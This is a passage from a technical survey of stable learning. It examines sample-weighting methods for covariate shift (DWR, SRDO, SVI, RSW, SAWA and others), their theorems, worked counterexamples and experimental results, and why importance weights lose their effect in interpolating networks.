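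But the full list permits it too. The theorem assumes a learner that can approximate any conditional expectation, so the earlier objection to weighting applies here as well. With enough data, such a learner doesn't need to select anything. Xu and colleagues argue informally for dropping the other features, on the grounds that their relations to the stable ones tend to change, so a model that leaves them out has fewer ways to fail.

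### Why unstable features drop out

Let $X_i$ be one feature and $X_{-i}$ all the others. Consider any weights that depend only on the features, make the features mutually independent, and give each feature a weighted mean of zero. If the weighted second moments are finite and $X_i$ is outside the minimal stable variable set, then with unlimited data its coefficient in the weighted regression is zero. The proof has four steps.

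1. The weights multiply all outcomes at a given $x$ by the same factor, so they don't change the distribution of $Y$ given $X$.
2. Since $X_i$ is outside the minimal set, $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X]$ is some function $f(X_{-i})$ of the other features.
3. In the weighted data, $X_i$ is independent of all the others jointly, so
$$\mathbb{E}_w[X_iY] = \mathbb{E}_w[X_i f(X_{-i})] = \mathbb{E}_w[X_i]\,\mathbb{E}_w[f(X_{-i})] = 0.$$
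4. Independent features have a diagonal covariance matrix, so the coefficient of $X_i$ is $\mathbb{E}_w[X_iY]/\mathbb{E}_w[X_i^2] = 0$.

The function $f$ can have any shape, so a linear regression can fit the outcome very badly and still give every unstable variable a coefficient of zero. This result extends the earlier argument about an omitted term $g(S)$ to any outcome with a well-defined mean.

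The third step requires mutual independence, so the three-variable example is not a counterexample to the theorem, even though it passed every pairwise test. The first step rules out weights that depend on the outcome. This excludes DWR as Kuang and colleagues published it, because their algorithm fits the weights and the coefficients together. Xu and colleagues' experiments use a version of DWR that omits the prediction loss and learns the weights from the features alone.

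### Why stable features can drop out too

The theorem about features inside the minimal set is weaker, because it establishes only that *some* independence weights give each such feature a non-zero coefficient. The proof uses an independent distribution for the other features under which the average outcome still varies with $X_i$, then a distribution for $X_i$ under which that variation has a linear trend. The weights are the product of these two distributions divided by the training distribution.

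Making those choices requires knowing how the outcome depends on the features, which is what the regression is meant to estimate. SRDO leaves no room for such choices, because its target is always the product of the features' training distributions. The theorem also applies to only one feature at a time, so the weights that preserve one stable variable may eliminate another.

Even this claim is too strong as printed. Let $Y = X_1X_2$ plus noise. Both features belong to the minimal stable variable set. But under any weights that meet the theorem's conditions,

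$$\beta_1 = \frac{\mathbb{E}_w[X_1^2X_2]}{\mathbb{E}_w[X_1^2]} = \mathbb{E}_w[X_2] = 0,$$

and the same goes for $\beta_2$. The proof overlooks the requirement that every weighted mean be zero. Dropping that requirement and adding an intercept to the regression fixes the example, because the coefficient of $X_1$ is then the weighted mean of $X_2$, which the weights can move away from zero. SRDO would still miss both features if their training means were zero.

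Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a stable variable can be linearly uncorrelated with the outcome after weighting, but expect this only "in very rare cases". A coefficient vanishes completely only through an exact cancellation, but a feature that acts mainly through interactions could easily have a coefficient too small to distinguish from noise.

### Estimated weights and finite samples

Both selection theorems assume perfect weights and unlimited data. A third theorem allows for errors in the weights and for a finite sample. Let $w$ be the ideal weights and $\hat w$ the estimated ones, and let $\epsilon^2 = \mathbb{E}[(w-\hat w)^2]$. Let $\beta_w$ be the coefficients that the ideal weights would give with unlimited data, and $\hat\beta$ the coefficients actually obtained from $n$ samples with $d$ features. With probability at least $1-3e^{-t}$, for large enough $n$,

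$$\|\hat\beta-\beta_w\|_2^2 \le \frac{4\delta\sigma^2(d+2\sqrt{td}+2t)}{nD} + \frac{8\delta B^2C^2(1+\epsilon)(1+\sqrt{8t})^2}{nD^2} + \frac{4\epsilon^2M}{D^2} + o(1/n).$$

Here $\delta$ is an upper limit on the estimated weights, $\sigma$ measures the noise, $B$ limits the length of the feature vector, $C$ limits what a linear model misses, and $M$ is a constant that depends on $w$ and the data distribution. The denominator contains

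$$D = \Lambda - \epsilon\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\|X\|_2^4},$$

where $\Lambda$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the weighted covariance matrix.

The first two terms shrink as $n$ grows, though large weights make both terms larger. The third doesn't depend directly on $n$, so more data reduce it only by improving the weights. Since the ideal coefficient of every unstable variable is zero, the bound also limits the combined size of their fitted coefficients.

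The theorem requires $D$ to be positive, which is a demanding condition. Suppose the features are standardised and the weights preserve each feature's marginal distribution, as SRDO's weights are meant to. Then $\Lambda=1$ and $\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\|X\|_2^4}$ is at least $d$, so $\epsilon$ must be below $1/d$. With ten features and an average weight of 1, the typical error in a weight must be less than 0.1. In the earlier two-variable example, with the features coded as −1 and 1, the limit is 0.5. The correct weights are 5 for the rare combinations and 0.556 for the common ones. Estimates of 3 and 0.778 would give an $\epsilon$ of 0.67, which is too large.

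DWR can violate the condition even with unlimited data. In the three-variable example, equal weights reduce DWR's loss to zero, but they differ from the independence weights by an $\epsilon$ of 1.33, which exceeds the limit of one third. Xu and colleagues attribute DWR's weaker results on complicated nonlinear outcomes to this condition.

For SRDO, they propose learning the weights with a loss called LSIF (least-squares importance fitting), which is

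$$L(\hat w) = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}[\hat w(X)^2] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{indep}}[\hat w(X)],$$

where the second average runs over the artificial data with independent features. This loss exceeds its minimum by exactly $\epsilon^2/2$, so minimising it directly targets the quantity in the theorem. Their experiments instead train SRDO's usual classifier and clip the weights to between $1/\gamma$ and $\gamma$, with $\gamma$ set to 5, 10 or 20. Clipping keeps $\delta$ small at the cost of a larger $\epsilon$ whenever the ideal weights lie outside that range.

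The proof also treats $\hat w$ as a fixed function, but in practice DWR and SRDO learn the weights from the same samples they then use in the regression. Splitting the data between the two steps would satisfy this assumption, though each step would have fewer samples.

### The synthetic tests

Xu and colleagues checked the theory in the experiments that compared DWR with SRDO, where five of the ten features were stable. They created environments by biased selection on $f(S)$, much as in the original DWR tests. The selection depends only on the features, so the environments differ by covariate shift and $S$ is the minimal stable variable set in all of them.

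Each method ranked the features. DWR and SRDO ranked them by the size of their weighted regression coefficients. The eight competitors included ordinary least squares, the lasso, random forests and a ranking by simple correlation. The experimenters then trained a small neural network to predict the outcome from each method's top five features, using one environment, and tested it in ten others.

Overall, DWR and SRDO ranked the stable variables highest and gave the lowest and least variable prediction error, except where DWR failed under strong spurious correlation. All the methods became worse at identifying the stable variables as that correlation grew. Xu and colleagues separately tested the network with varying numbers of SRDO's top-ranked features, and it predicted best with five. With fewer, it lacked information about the outcome. Its predictions also worsened with more than five,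 which supports their informal case for a minimal set, since a network with unlimited data should have been able to ignore the extra features.

The tests are easier than a real problem in two ways. Taking the top five features uses the true number of stable variables, which nobody would know in practice. Every stable variable also has a direct linear effect on the outcome, with a coefficient of at least one third in absolute value, and SRDO's rankings largely follow the size of those coefficients. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about stable variables that act only through interactions, which the second selection theorem doesn't handle well either.

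### The conditions behind the theorems

The results rest on five conditions:

1. The features are recorded and fixed. A network that changes its features during training falls outside the theory, and so does an outcome that depends on an unrecorded factor whose relation to the features changes.
2. Every combination of feature values has positive density in training. StableNet's flexible PACS test breaks this condition, because none of the training dogs were sketches.
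3. The distribution of the outcome given the features is the same in training and test.
4. The test data cover the same range of feature values as the training data. The NICO tests with entirely new contexts go beyond this range.
5. The weights are exact and the data unlimited. The finite-sample theorem relaxes this condition, but only for small errors in the weights.

The theory also assumes that the outcome has a meaningful average and that predicting this average minimises the loss. Squared loss and binary cross-entropy meet the second condition, but absolute error does not, because the median minimises it. Xu and colleagues leave classification with more than two classes to future work, so their theorems don't directly cover StableNet's results on PACS or VLCS.

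The third condition is the hardest to check, because a single training distribution contains no information about how the outcome will behave under other distributions. It also determines whether the method finds causes. The 2019 ICML tutorial *Causal Inference and Stable Learning* describes the aim as extracting causal knowledge from observational data to make learning algorithms more stable and easier to interpret. Cui and Athey express a similar aim in the title of their 2022 *Nature Machine Intelligence* article, "Stable learning establishes some common ground between causal inference and machine learning". Xu and colleagues show that the two aims coincide if $Y = f(S) + \varepsilon$, with noise $\varepsilon$ independent of all the features, because the minimal stable variable set then consists of the direct causes of $Y$. But a feature can also predict the outcome because the outcome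 influences it.

### A colour that the method keeps by design

*ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022), which shares an author, Peng Cui, with Xu and colleagues' work, uses an example with coloured handwritten digits. The label is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The digit's shape matches the label in 75% of the training images, and its colour, red or green, matches in 85%. Shape and colour are independent given the label. In the test environment, colour matches the label only 10% of the time, while shape still matches it 75% of the time.

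| Shape | Colour | Share of training data | Independence weight | Share after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| matches label | matches label | 63.75% | 0.741 | 47.2% |
| matches label | doesn't match | 11.25% | 1.538 | 17.3% |
| doesn't match | matches label | 21.25% | 1.538 | 32.7% |
| doesn't match | doesn't match | 3.75% | 0.741 | 2.8% |

The training shares come from Lin and colleagues, while the weighted figures and later calculations on this example are this report's own. Shape and colour indicate the same label in 67.5% of the training images, so weighting those images by $0.5/0.675$ and the others by $0.5/0.325$ makes the two features independent. After weighting, colour still matches the label in about 80% of images, but shape in only about 65%.

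The weights worked perfectly, but they could not have removed colour, because colour changes the average outcome even when shape is known. When both shape and colour indicate a 1, the label is 1 in 94% of training images. When shape indicates a 1 and colour a 0, the label is 1 in only 35%. Colour therefore belongs to the minimal stable variable set of the training distribution. In the test environment, the 94% falls to 25%, a change that the third condition rules out.

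With everything coded as −1 or 1, a linear regression gives coefficients of 0.29 for shape and 0.60 for colour, both with and without the weights. The weights make no difference because the regression is correctly specified, so there is no misspecification error to correct. Both the weighted and unweighted models follow the colour whenever the two features disagree, so their accuracy is 85% in training and 10% in the test environment. Lin and colleagues trained an ordinary network on images of this kind and got 86.4% accuracy in training and 14.5% in the test. A network restricted to the shape reached 72.1% in the test.

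The damage depends on how much uncertainty the stable variable leaves. The next table keeps colour at 85% and varies the reliability of shape.

| Shape matches label | Same, after weighting | Colour matches label, after weighting |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 65% | 80% |
| 90% | 80% | 68% |
| 99% | 97% | 53% |
| 100% | 100% | 50% |

If shape determined the label completely, colour would add nothing and the weights would remove its association with the label, as intended. At 99%, colour still belongs to the minimal set, but the weights leave it with little predictive power. Photographs of dogs and cats are probably close to this end of the table, since people label them by looking at the animal. A medical outcome that the recorded features predict only loosely is closer to the other end. In that case, a feature that reflects the diagnosis, such as a treatment already given, can add a lot of information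 that disappears in another hospital.

A better balancing loss wouldn't solve this problem. Lin and colleagues describe two processes that produce the same training distribution. In the first, shape matches the label in 75% of cases in both environments, while colour matches it in 80% of cases in one environment and 90% in the other. In the second, colour matches the label in 85% of cases in both environments, while shape matches it in 80% of cases in one environment and 70% in the other. Under either process, an equal mixture of the two environments gives the figures in the first table, so someone who sees only the mixed images and labels can't tell which feature to trust. Lin and colleagues prove a general version of this result.

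They confirmed it by building a second image set in which colour was the reliable feature. EIIL, which infers the environments from the errors of an ordinary model, reached 67.2% test accuracy when shape was reliable but 17.8% when colour was. Invariant risk minimisation, which learns features for which the same classifier is best in every environment, reached 66.4% and 84.7% respectively, but it needed the environment labels. When those labels are unavailable, Lin and colleagues propose using a recorded variable that carries some information about the environment, such as when or where each sample was collected.

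## What weighting costs in data, and the repairs of 2020 to 2026

Weighting can fail even when the stability assumption holds, because it may leave too little data to learn from. Two features are enough to calculate the loss. Let $S$ and $V$ be binary and evenly split, and let them agree in a fraction $r$ of the training samples. To make them independent and keep both evenly split, the agreeing samples must carry half of the total weight and the disagreeing samples the other half. If the weights average one, each agreeing sample gets $0.5/r$ and each disagreeing sample $0.5/(1-r)$, so

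$$\mathbb{E}[w^2] = r\left(\frac{0.5}{r}\right)^2 + (1-r)\left(\frac{0.5}{1-r}\right)^2 = \frac{1}{4r(1-r)} .$$

The effective share is the effective sample size divided by the actual one. It equals $1/\mathbb{E}[w^2] = 4r(1-r)$, or $1-\rho^2$, where $\rho = 2r-1$ is the correlation.

| Agreement $r$ | Correlation | Effective share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 75% |
| 0.90 | 0.8 | 36% |
| 0.95 | 0.9 | 19% |
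| 0.99 | 0.98 | 4% |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

The losses multiply as features are added. Suppose ten features form five independent pairs, and the features in each pair agree 90% of the time. A sample's weight is then the product of five pair weights, and the effective share is $0.36^5$, or 0.6%, so ten thousand samples have an effective sample size of about 60.

A method that removes only pairwise correlations loses slightly less data. If every feature stays evenly split, the best non-negative weights for the five pairs give an effective share of about 3.4%. These weights are zero for the 92% of samples in which fewer than two pairs disagree.

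Much of this data loss is avoidable. Removing the last part of a correlation loses the most data. Reducing agreement from 90% to 75% leaves an effective share of 80%, and going on to 50% brings it down to 36%. Correlations among stable variables also do no harm to the coefficient of $V$, provided that $V$ is independent of them jointly. If four of the five pairs consist of two stable variables each, decorrelating only the fifth pair keeps 36% of the sample instead of 0.6%, but this requires knowing which pair to decorrelate.

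### Grouping the features first

*Stable Learning via Differentiated Variable Decorrelation* (2020) uses extra, unlabelled data from several environments to determine which correlations to remove. Its method, DVD, clusters features by how stable their correlations are across those environments, then learns weights that remove only the correlations between features in different clusters. A dog's ears and muzzle appear together in every environment, so they should fall into one cluster, and water should fall into another.

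DVD needs data from more than one environment, so it loses one of the main attractions of stable learning, which is that a single training environment suffices. The extra data need no outcome labels, but the environment of each sample must be known. The clustering can also fail if the environments are too similar. If every hospital in the data gives walking sticks only to the very old, age and walking sticks will be put in the same cluster, and the weights will not remove the correlation between them, even if it does not hold at the next hospital.

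### Alternating selection and weighting

*Stable Learning via Sparse Variable Independence*, presented at AAAI in 2023, tries to find the stable variables with the outcome labels instead. The method, SVI, repeats three steps:

1. Learn sample weights with the DWR loss.
2. Fit a weighted regression in which each feature $j$ passes through a gate, a random number between 0 and 1 whose centre $\mu_j$ the method learns. A penalty on the expected number of open gates pushes the regression to use few features.
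3. Treat $\mu_j$ as the probability that feature $j$ is stable, and multiply the covariance of features $j$ and $k$ in the DWR loss by $1-\mu_j\mu_k$ before the next round.

Two features that both appear stable get a multiplier near zero, so the next set of weights leaves their correlation alone. At the end, SVI keeps the features whose $\mu_j$ exceeds a threshold and fits an ordinary, unweighted regression to them, so the reduced effective sample size affects only the feature selection.

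The tests used Gaussian features, with correlations of 0.9 among the stable variables and 0.1 among the unstable ones. The outcome was linear except for the product term $S_1S_2S_3$, and selection bias created a correlation between a tenth of the features and the outcome. For a training bias rate of 2.5, the table gives the average error over the test environments, with the stability error in brackets.

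| Method | 1,000 samples | 2,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| OLS | 0.435 (0.084) | 0.428 (0.084) |
| Gates without weights | 0.498 (0.133) | 0.471 (0.116) |
| DWR | 0.586 (0.043) | 0.421 (0.027) |
| SVI, one round | 0.374 (0.023) | 0.380 (0.038) |
| SVI, all rounds | 0.356 (0.020) | 0.357 (0.013) |

At 1,000 samples, DWR had the largest error of any method in the table, though its error varied less across environments than that of OLS. With small samples, its effective sample size fell to as little as a tenth of the actual sample size. Gates alone also did worse than OLS, so the gain comes from combining gates with weights. Most of that gain appears in the first round, before the gates affect the weights. This suggests that, at least at 1,000 samples, selecting features and then refitting without weights matters more than preserving the correlations among stable variables.

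For nonlinear outcomes, SVI replaces DWR with SRDO. This version runs only one round because SRDO shuffles the features, which leaves no obvious place for the feedback. With 25,000 samples and a training bias rate of 2, its average error was 0.126, compared with 0.249 for a plain network and 0.176 for a network with gates but no weights. On King County house prices, SVI beat the other methods in four of five test periods. In another test, the methods learned to predict income from census data on white women only. They differed little on other groups of women, and SVI lost the least accuracy on men.

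The theoretical case for SVI is that sparsity can make up for imperfect weights. Its theorem concerns the lasso, which the algorithm itself replaces with gates. Suppose the outcome is $S\beta_S + g(S)$ plus noise, where $g$ is the part that a linear model misses. If, for every unstable variable,

$$\left|\mathrm{Cov}(V,S)\,\mathrm{Cov}(S)^{-1}\,\mathrm{sign}(\beta_S)\right| \le 1-\eta$$

for some positive $\eta$, the lasso selects exactly the stable variables with a probability that approaches one as the sample grows. With a single stable variable and standardised features, any correlation below $1$ is weak enough.

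The theorem's proof works only if $V$ is also uncorrelated with $g(S)$, a condition the theorem does not state. Weighting is supposed to remove this correlation. If we add $S_2$ to the outcome of the earlier three-variable example, so that $Y = S_1 + S_2 + S_1S_2$, the left side of the inequality is zero, but the lasso's coefficient for $V$ still tends to 0.8.

Leaving the correlations among stable variables intact can also make the inequality harder to satisfy. Suppose $S_1$ and $S_2$ have coefficients of opposite sign. $V$'s correlations with them must then differ by less than 1 if $S_1$ and $S_2$ are uncorrelated, but by less than 0.1 if their correlation is 0.9. If the coefficients have the same sign, the correlation makes the inequality easier to satisfy.

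The feedback can also reinforce errors. If the gates treat an unstable variable as stable, the multiplier on its covariances with the stable variables falls towards zero, and the next weights preserve the spurious correlation that caused the error. *Sparse Variable Independence* (SVI) reports experiments in which the rounds converged to the right features, but does not prove that they will. In those experiments, the unstable variables were nearly uncorrelated with one another. *Sample Weight Averaging for Stable Prediction* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested SVI with correlations of 0.7 among the stable variables and among the unstable ones. With 1,000 samples and a bias rate of 2.5, SVI's average error was 0.706, worse than the 0.602 of OLS. With 2,000 samples, SVI's error fell to 0.458.

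### Many random weightings instead of one

In *Covariate-Shift Generalization via Random Sample Weighting*, another AAAI paper of 2023, He, Shen and colleagues drop the goal of independence. Their method, RSW, draws several random weighting functions of the features at every training step. These weights change how $V$ correlates with the outcome but do not change the outcome's distribution given the features, so each weighted copy of the data serves as a different environment. RSW then applies an invariance penalty, which pushes the model towards features whose coefficients are near their best values in all the copies at once.

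No single weighting has to make the features independent, so each can be more even than the weights in the five-pair example. RSW draws new functions at each step because the coefficient of $V$ may look stable by chance in any small set of copies.

The supporting theorem considers one stable and one unstable variable, both standardised. It assumes that the random weights leave the variances of $S$ and $V$ and their correlation $\rho$ unchanged, and that $\mathbb{E}_w[Vg(S)]$ varies more from one weighting to the next than $\mathbb{E}_w[Sg(S)]$ does. It concludes that the fitted coefficient of $V$ varies more than that of $S$. Writing out the regression shows how close the conclusion is to the assumption:

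$$\mathrm{Var}(\beta_V)-\mathrm{Var}(\beta_S) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}\bigl(\mathbb{E}_w[Vg(S)]\bigr)-\mathrm{Var}\bigl(\mathbb{E}_w[Sg(S)]\bigr)}{1-\rho^2} .$$

The two differences always have the same sign, so the theorem leaves open whether random weights disturb $V$ more than $S$. He and colleagues assume they do, because spurious correlations are unstable across real environments. But the weights are drawn without knowing which features belong to $V$ and which to $S$, so whether the assumption holds depends on the data and the family of weighting functions. He and colleagues expect ordinary weighting functions to work without careful design.

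In the first simulation, with ten features and 1,000 training samples, two versions of RSW each had a mean squared error of 0.42, against 0.58 for ERM, 0.52 for DWR and 0.48 for EIIL. In the worst of the ten test environments, the errors were about 0.6 for RSW, 1.15 for ERM and 0.92 for DWR. RSW beat DWR in all six settings, but it did not always beat methods that infer environments. Splitting the data with K-means, a standard clustering method, gave a slightly lower error than RSW when the nonlinear term was strongest (0.525 against 0.534 and 0.539 for the two RSW versions), and EIIL matched RSW with 30 features.

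RSW also did best on a set of coloured digits in which colour matched the digit's class in most training images but few test images. The experimenters chose the colours before adding random errors to the labels, so, unlike in Lin and colleagues' example, colour adds no information about the label once the shape is known.

### Averaging several sets of weights

Yu and colleagues' own proposal, SAWA, is simpler. It runs the same weight-learning algorithm ten times from different random starting points and averages each sample's ten weights. The runs can proceed in parallel, and they need outcome or environment labels only if the underlying algorithm does.

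Averaging works only if the average of good weights is also good, which isn't true of DWR's loss in general. Suppose two binary features always agree. Weights that keep only the samples where both are 1 bring the covariance to zero, because neither feature varies any more. Weights that keep only the samples where both are 0 do the same, but averaging the two sets of weights restores the perfect correlation. Yu and colleagues therefore analyse a stricter version of DWR that also fixes every feature's weighted mean at zero. All the conditions are then linear in the weights, so any average of solutions is also a solution. With $p$ features and more than $p(p+1)/2+1$ samples (56 for ten features), there are infinitely many solutions if any exist.

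If each set of weights has mean square $a$, and the average product of two different sets is $b$, the average of $K$ sets has mean square

$$b + \frac{a-b}{K} .$$

With $a=5$ and $b=3$, for example, averaging ten sets raises the effective share from 20% to 31%. More sets bring it closer to a third but never above it. In Yu and colleagues' tests, using more than ten sets added negligible benefit.

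Averaging the weights from ten runs removes only unnecessary unevenness. In the two-feature case with 90% agreement, any weights that make the features independent and keep them evenly split must give each of the four combinations a quarter of the total, so no average can have an effective sample size above 36% of the actual one. Averaging also can't correct a loss that misses three-way dependence, because all ten runs use that loss. Under the stricter version of DWR, one could also find the solution with the largest effective sample size directly, by minimising the sum of squared weights subject to the linear conditions. Zubizarreta's minimum-variance weights for causal inference use the same idea.

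The next table shows average errors when the stable variables have a correlation of 0.9 and the training bias rate is 2.1.

| Method | 1,000 samples | 2,000 samples | 15,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLS | 0.393 | 0.388 | 0.382 |
| DWR | 0.600 | 0.464 | 0.391 |
| DWR with SAWA | 0.507 | 0.407 | 0.375 |
| SRDO | 0.405 | 0.410 | 0.428 |
| SRDO with SAWA | 0.392 | 0.407 | 0.418 |

SAWA improved both methods at every sample size, but DWR still needed 15,000 samples to beat unweighted regression on average error. The improvement was much larger for SRDO on nonlinear outcomes, where its average error fell from 0.469 to 0.201 with 25,000 samples and a bias rate of 2.2. This suggests that much of SRDO's error there came from differences between training runs of the classifier. On tabular data, Yu and colleagues report gains in most of the house-price periods and on five census tasks, for which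 they trained a model on data from Alabama or South Carolina and tested it on the other states.

### One feature at a time

If the aim is to find out which features matter, there is no need to decorrelate them all at once. Fröhlich, Durst and Behr (2025), in *Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting*, make one feature $X_j$ independent of the others with the weights

$$w_j(x) = \frac{P(x_j)}{P(x_j \mid x_{-j})} .$$

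This is propensity weighting with $X_j$ as the treatment, and it requires no knowledge of the test distribution. In the five-pair example, each feature depends only on its partner, so the effective share is 36% whichever feature is the treatment. However, each feature needs its own set of weights, extra work that the 2018 methods avoided by learning a single set.

A random forest can use many sets of weights, because each branching point in a tree splits the data on one feature. Fröhlich and colleagues compute separate weights for each candidate feature at each branching point and choose the split that most reduces the weighted error. They also set a minimum effective share, 25% in their study. If a set of weights falls below it, the method caps the largest weights and spreads the excess over the other samples. Raising the minimum favours accuracy on data like the training data over decorrelation.

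In one simulation, the outcome was $X_1+X_2$ plus noise. $X_1$ and $X_2$ had a correlation of 0.4 with each other, and each had a correlation of 0.8 with an irrelevant feature, $X_3$, so an ordinary forest tends to overrate $X_3$. Fröhlich and colleagues scored how well the importance ranking separated relevant from irrelevant features, where 1 is perfect. With 5,000 samples and 100 features, weighting raised the score from 0.417 to 0.999 for discrete features and from 0.417 to 0.656 for continuous ones. With 500 samples, the discrete score stayed at 0.417.

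Prediction under a shift also improved. On test data with independent features, the share of variance explained rose from 60% to 79% in the discrete case with 5,000 samples, while accuracy on data like the training data hardly changed. The method depends on a good estimate of $P(x_j \mid x_{-j})$, which the study obtained with simple regression models. It can still miss a feature that acts only through an interaction.

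### Weights without an upper limit

Weights are always bounded for binary features with full overlap, but may be unbounded for continuous features. In *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026) study importance weights that can grow without limit. In their setting the analyst has unlabelled samples from the test distribution, whereas in stable learning the analyst has no information about it.

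Unbounded weights do not always waste much data. If the training inputs are uniform on $[0,1]$ and the test density is $-\log x$, the weight $\theta(x) = -\log x$ grows without bound near zero, but its mean square is 2, so the effective share of the data is 50%. Very large weights only need to be rare enough, so Liu and colleagues require $\mathbb{E}[\theta^m]$ to be finite for some $m$ above 2.

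Their estimator avoids fitting $\theta$ directly. It compares the test distribution with a mixture of the training and test distributions, which gives the relative ratio

$$\phi = \frac{\theta}{\alpha\theta + 1-\alpha},$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of test data in the mixture. This ratio never exceeds $1/\alpha$, so a kernel method can estimate it. The estimator then truncates the result and converts it back to $\theta$, with a cap that rises as the sample grows.

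Liu and colleagues prove that weighted kernel regression then learns at nearly the best possible rate, given enough unlabelled data. For $n$ labelled samples, they require about $n^{1+1/(2\iota)}$ unlabelled ones from each distribution, where $\iota \ge 1/2$ measures the smoothness of $\phi$. In the roughest case, $\iota = 1/2$, a thousand labelled samples require about a million unlabelled ones from each distribution, ignoring constants. They also assume that the model class contains the true function and leave misspecification, the main reason for weighting in stable learning, to future work.

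Their moment condition nevertheless reveals a problem for SRDO, whose target is the product of the features' separate distributions. For two Gaussian features with correlation $\rho$, the effective share under the exact weights is

$$\frac{\sqrt{1-4\rho^2}}{1-\rho^2} \quad \text{for } |\rho| < \tfrac12 ,$$

and zero for stronger correlations, where the mean squared weight is infinite. At a correlation of 0.3 the share is 88%, and at 0.45 it is 55%. At 0.5 and above, the effective share shrinks towards zero as the sample grows, and Liu and colleagues' condition fails too. The simulations of SVI and SAWA draw stable variables with correlations of 0.7 or 0.9, well beyond this limit. SRDO survives there because its classifier gives finite weights, which cannot be the exact ones. This may be why its average error in the SAWA table rose slightly between 1,000 and 15,000 samples while DWR's fell,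 though Yu and colleagues did not test that explanation.

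## Why sample weights lose their effect in networks that fit every label, 2019 to 2026

All the repairs so far depend on the weights changing the fitted model. This holds for a linear regression on ten features. It can't fit 1,000 outcomes exactly, and the weights determine how its errors are distributed across the samples. But a deep network with more parameters than training samples can often fit every training label, and is then called an interpolating network. Such a network doesn't have to trade one sample's error against another's, so its sample weights can lose nearly all their effect.

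### A weight shifts the margin by its logarithm

Code the two classes as $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, and let the sign of the network's output $f(x)$ be its prediction. The margin of a sample is $m = y f(x)$, which is positive when the prediction is right and large when the network is confident. The usual classification loss, $\log(1+e^{-m})$, is close to $e^{-m}$ for large margins. Multiplying it by a weight $w$ gives

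$$w\,e^{-m} = e^{-(m-\ln w)} .$$

A weight of 10 has the same effect as subtracting 2.3 from the sample's margin. That change is large when margins are around 1 but negligible when they are around 100. Once a model classifies every training sample correctly, scaling up its parameters always lowers the loss, so the margins keep growing.

Stable learning usually needs modest shifts. In the earlier two-variable example, the weights differ by a factor of 9 at 90% agreement, which gives a shift of 2.2, the natural logarithm of 9. At 99% agreement, they differ by a factor of 99, and the shift is 4.6.

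In a classifier with one input, the effect of sample weights fades as the slope grows. Suppose the classifier $f(x)=\theta x+b$ is trained with the loss $e^{-m}$, where $m$ is the margin, on a positive sample at $x=1$ with weight 10 and a negative sample at $x=-1$ with weight 1. Equal weights would put the boundary between the classes at 0. With these weights, the best intercept for a given slope $\theta$ is $b=\tfrac12\ln 10 \approx 1.15$, which moves the boundary towards the negative sample, to $-1.15/\theta$. The boundary is at −0.58 for a slope of 2, −0.12 for a slope of 10, and −0.06 for a slope of 20. The slope grows only with the logarithm of the training time, so going from 10 to 20 takes about 22,000 times as long as reaching 10.

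For linear classifiers in general, gradient descent on data that a linear boundary can separate ends up pointing in the maximum-margin direction,

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_{\|\theta\|=1}\ \min_i\ y_i\,\theta\cdot x_i ,$$

which makes the smallest margin as large as possible. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, give a simple reason why weights don't alter it. A weight of 3 is equivalent to including the sample three times, and the maximum-margin boundary depends on where the samples are, not on how many copies there are. The argument requires positive weights. A weight of zero removes the sample and can move the boundary permanently.

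### Cats, dogs and weights of up to 256

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested whether ordinary deep networks behave this way. They trained a convolutional network to distinguish cats from dogs on 5,000 images of each from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. They tried 17 weightings, from 256:1 in favour of cats to 256:1 in favour of dogs, and trained the network with each one from nine random starting points for 1,000 epochs (passes through the data).

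Early in training, the weights strongly affected the share of test images that the networks called dogs. By the end of training, the weights had no clear relation to that share. For the average test image, 82% of the differently weighted networks chose the same label, compared with 78% of networks that differed only in their random starting point. These figures aren't quite comparable, because the first uses a majority vote over nine runs for each weighting, which removes some randomness, while the second uses single runs.

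Shimodaira's analysis already implies that weights are unnecessary when the labels are unambiguous and the network is flexible enough to be correctly specified. To test whether this explained the weights' small effect, Byrd and Lipton flipped 5% of the training labels in each class. This made the true relation noisy, but the network could still fit every label, and the weights still had little effect on the share of images it classified as dogs. The weights' effect therefore depends on whether the model can separate the training sample, even if no model could separate the two classes in the population.

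Byrd and Lipton found that an $L_2$ penalty, which discourages large parameters, restored part of the sample weights' effect, but dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, did not. In a residual network, the same type of network as StableNet's ResNet-18, the sample weights still had an effect after 1,000 epochs, but it vanished when they removed batch normalisation. They could not explain how batch normalisation preserves the effect. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), a small replication, found the same results for $L_2$ regularisation and dropout, but only when the training classes were balanced.

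### Fixed weights and changing weights

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved how fast the effect fades in linear classifiers. For fixed weights between $1/M$ and $M$, rescaled to sum to one, they show that after $t$ steps of gradient descent

$$\left\|\frac{\theta^{(t)}}{\|\theta^{(t)}\|}-\theta^*\right\| \lesssim \frac{\log n + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^*\,\|\,w) + M}{\gamma^*\log t} .$$

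Here $\gamma^*$ is the maximum margin, and $p^*$ is how much each sample contributes to determining the maximum-margin boundary. Only the samples nearest the boundary contribute. The divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the sample weights are from $p^*$. Emphasising samples near the boundary therefore speeds up convergence, but every choice of sample weights leads to the same final direction. If no linear boundary separates the data, the sample weights still affect the final solution.

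Their result for neural networks is weaker. It covers networks without bias terms whose output scales with a power of their parameters, trained with a penalty on parameter size. As the penalty shrinks towards zero, the smallest margin, after normalising the parameters, approaches its maximum whatever the sample weights. But two networks with the same smallest margin can classify new images differently, so this doesn't prove that training with and without sample weights leads to the same classifier.

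StableNet chooses new weights for every batch, which puts it outside these theorems. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, extended the theory to weights that change during training. Their simplest case is a linear model with more parameters than samples, squared loss and linearly independent inputs. If sample $i$ has weight $q_i^{(t)}$ at step $t$ and the learning rate is $\eta$, gradient descent updates the parameters by

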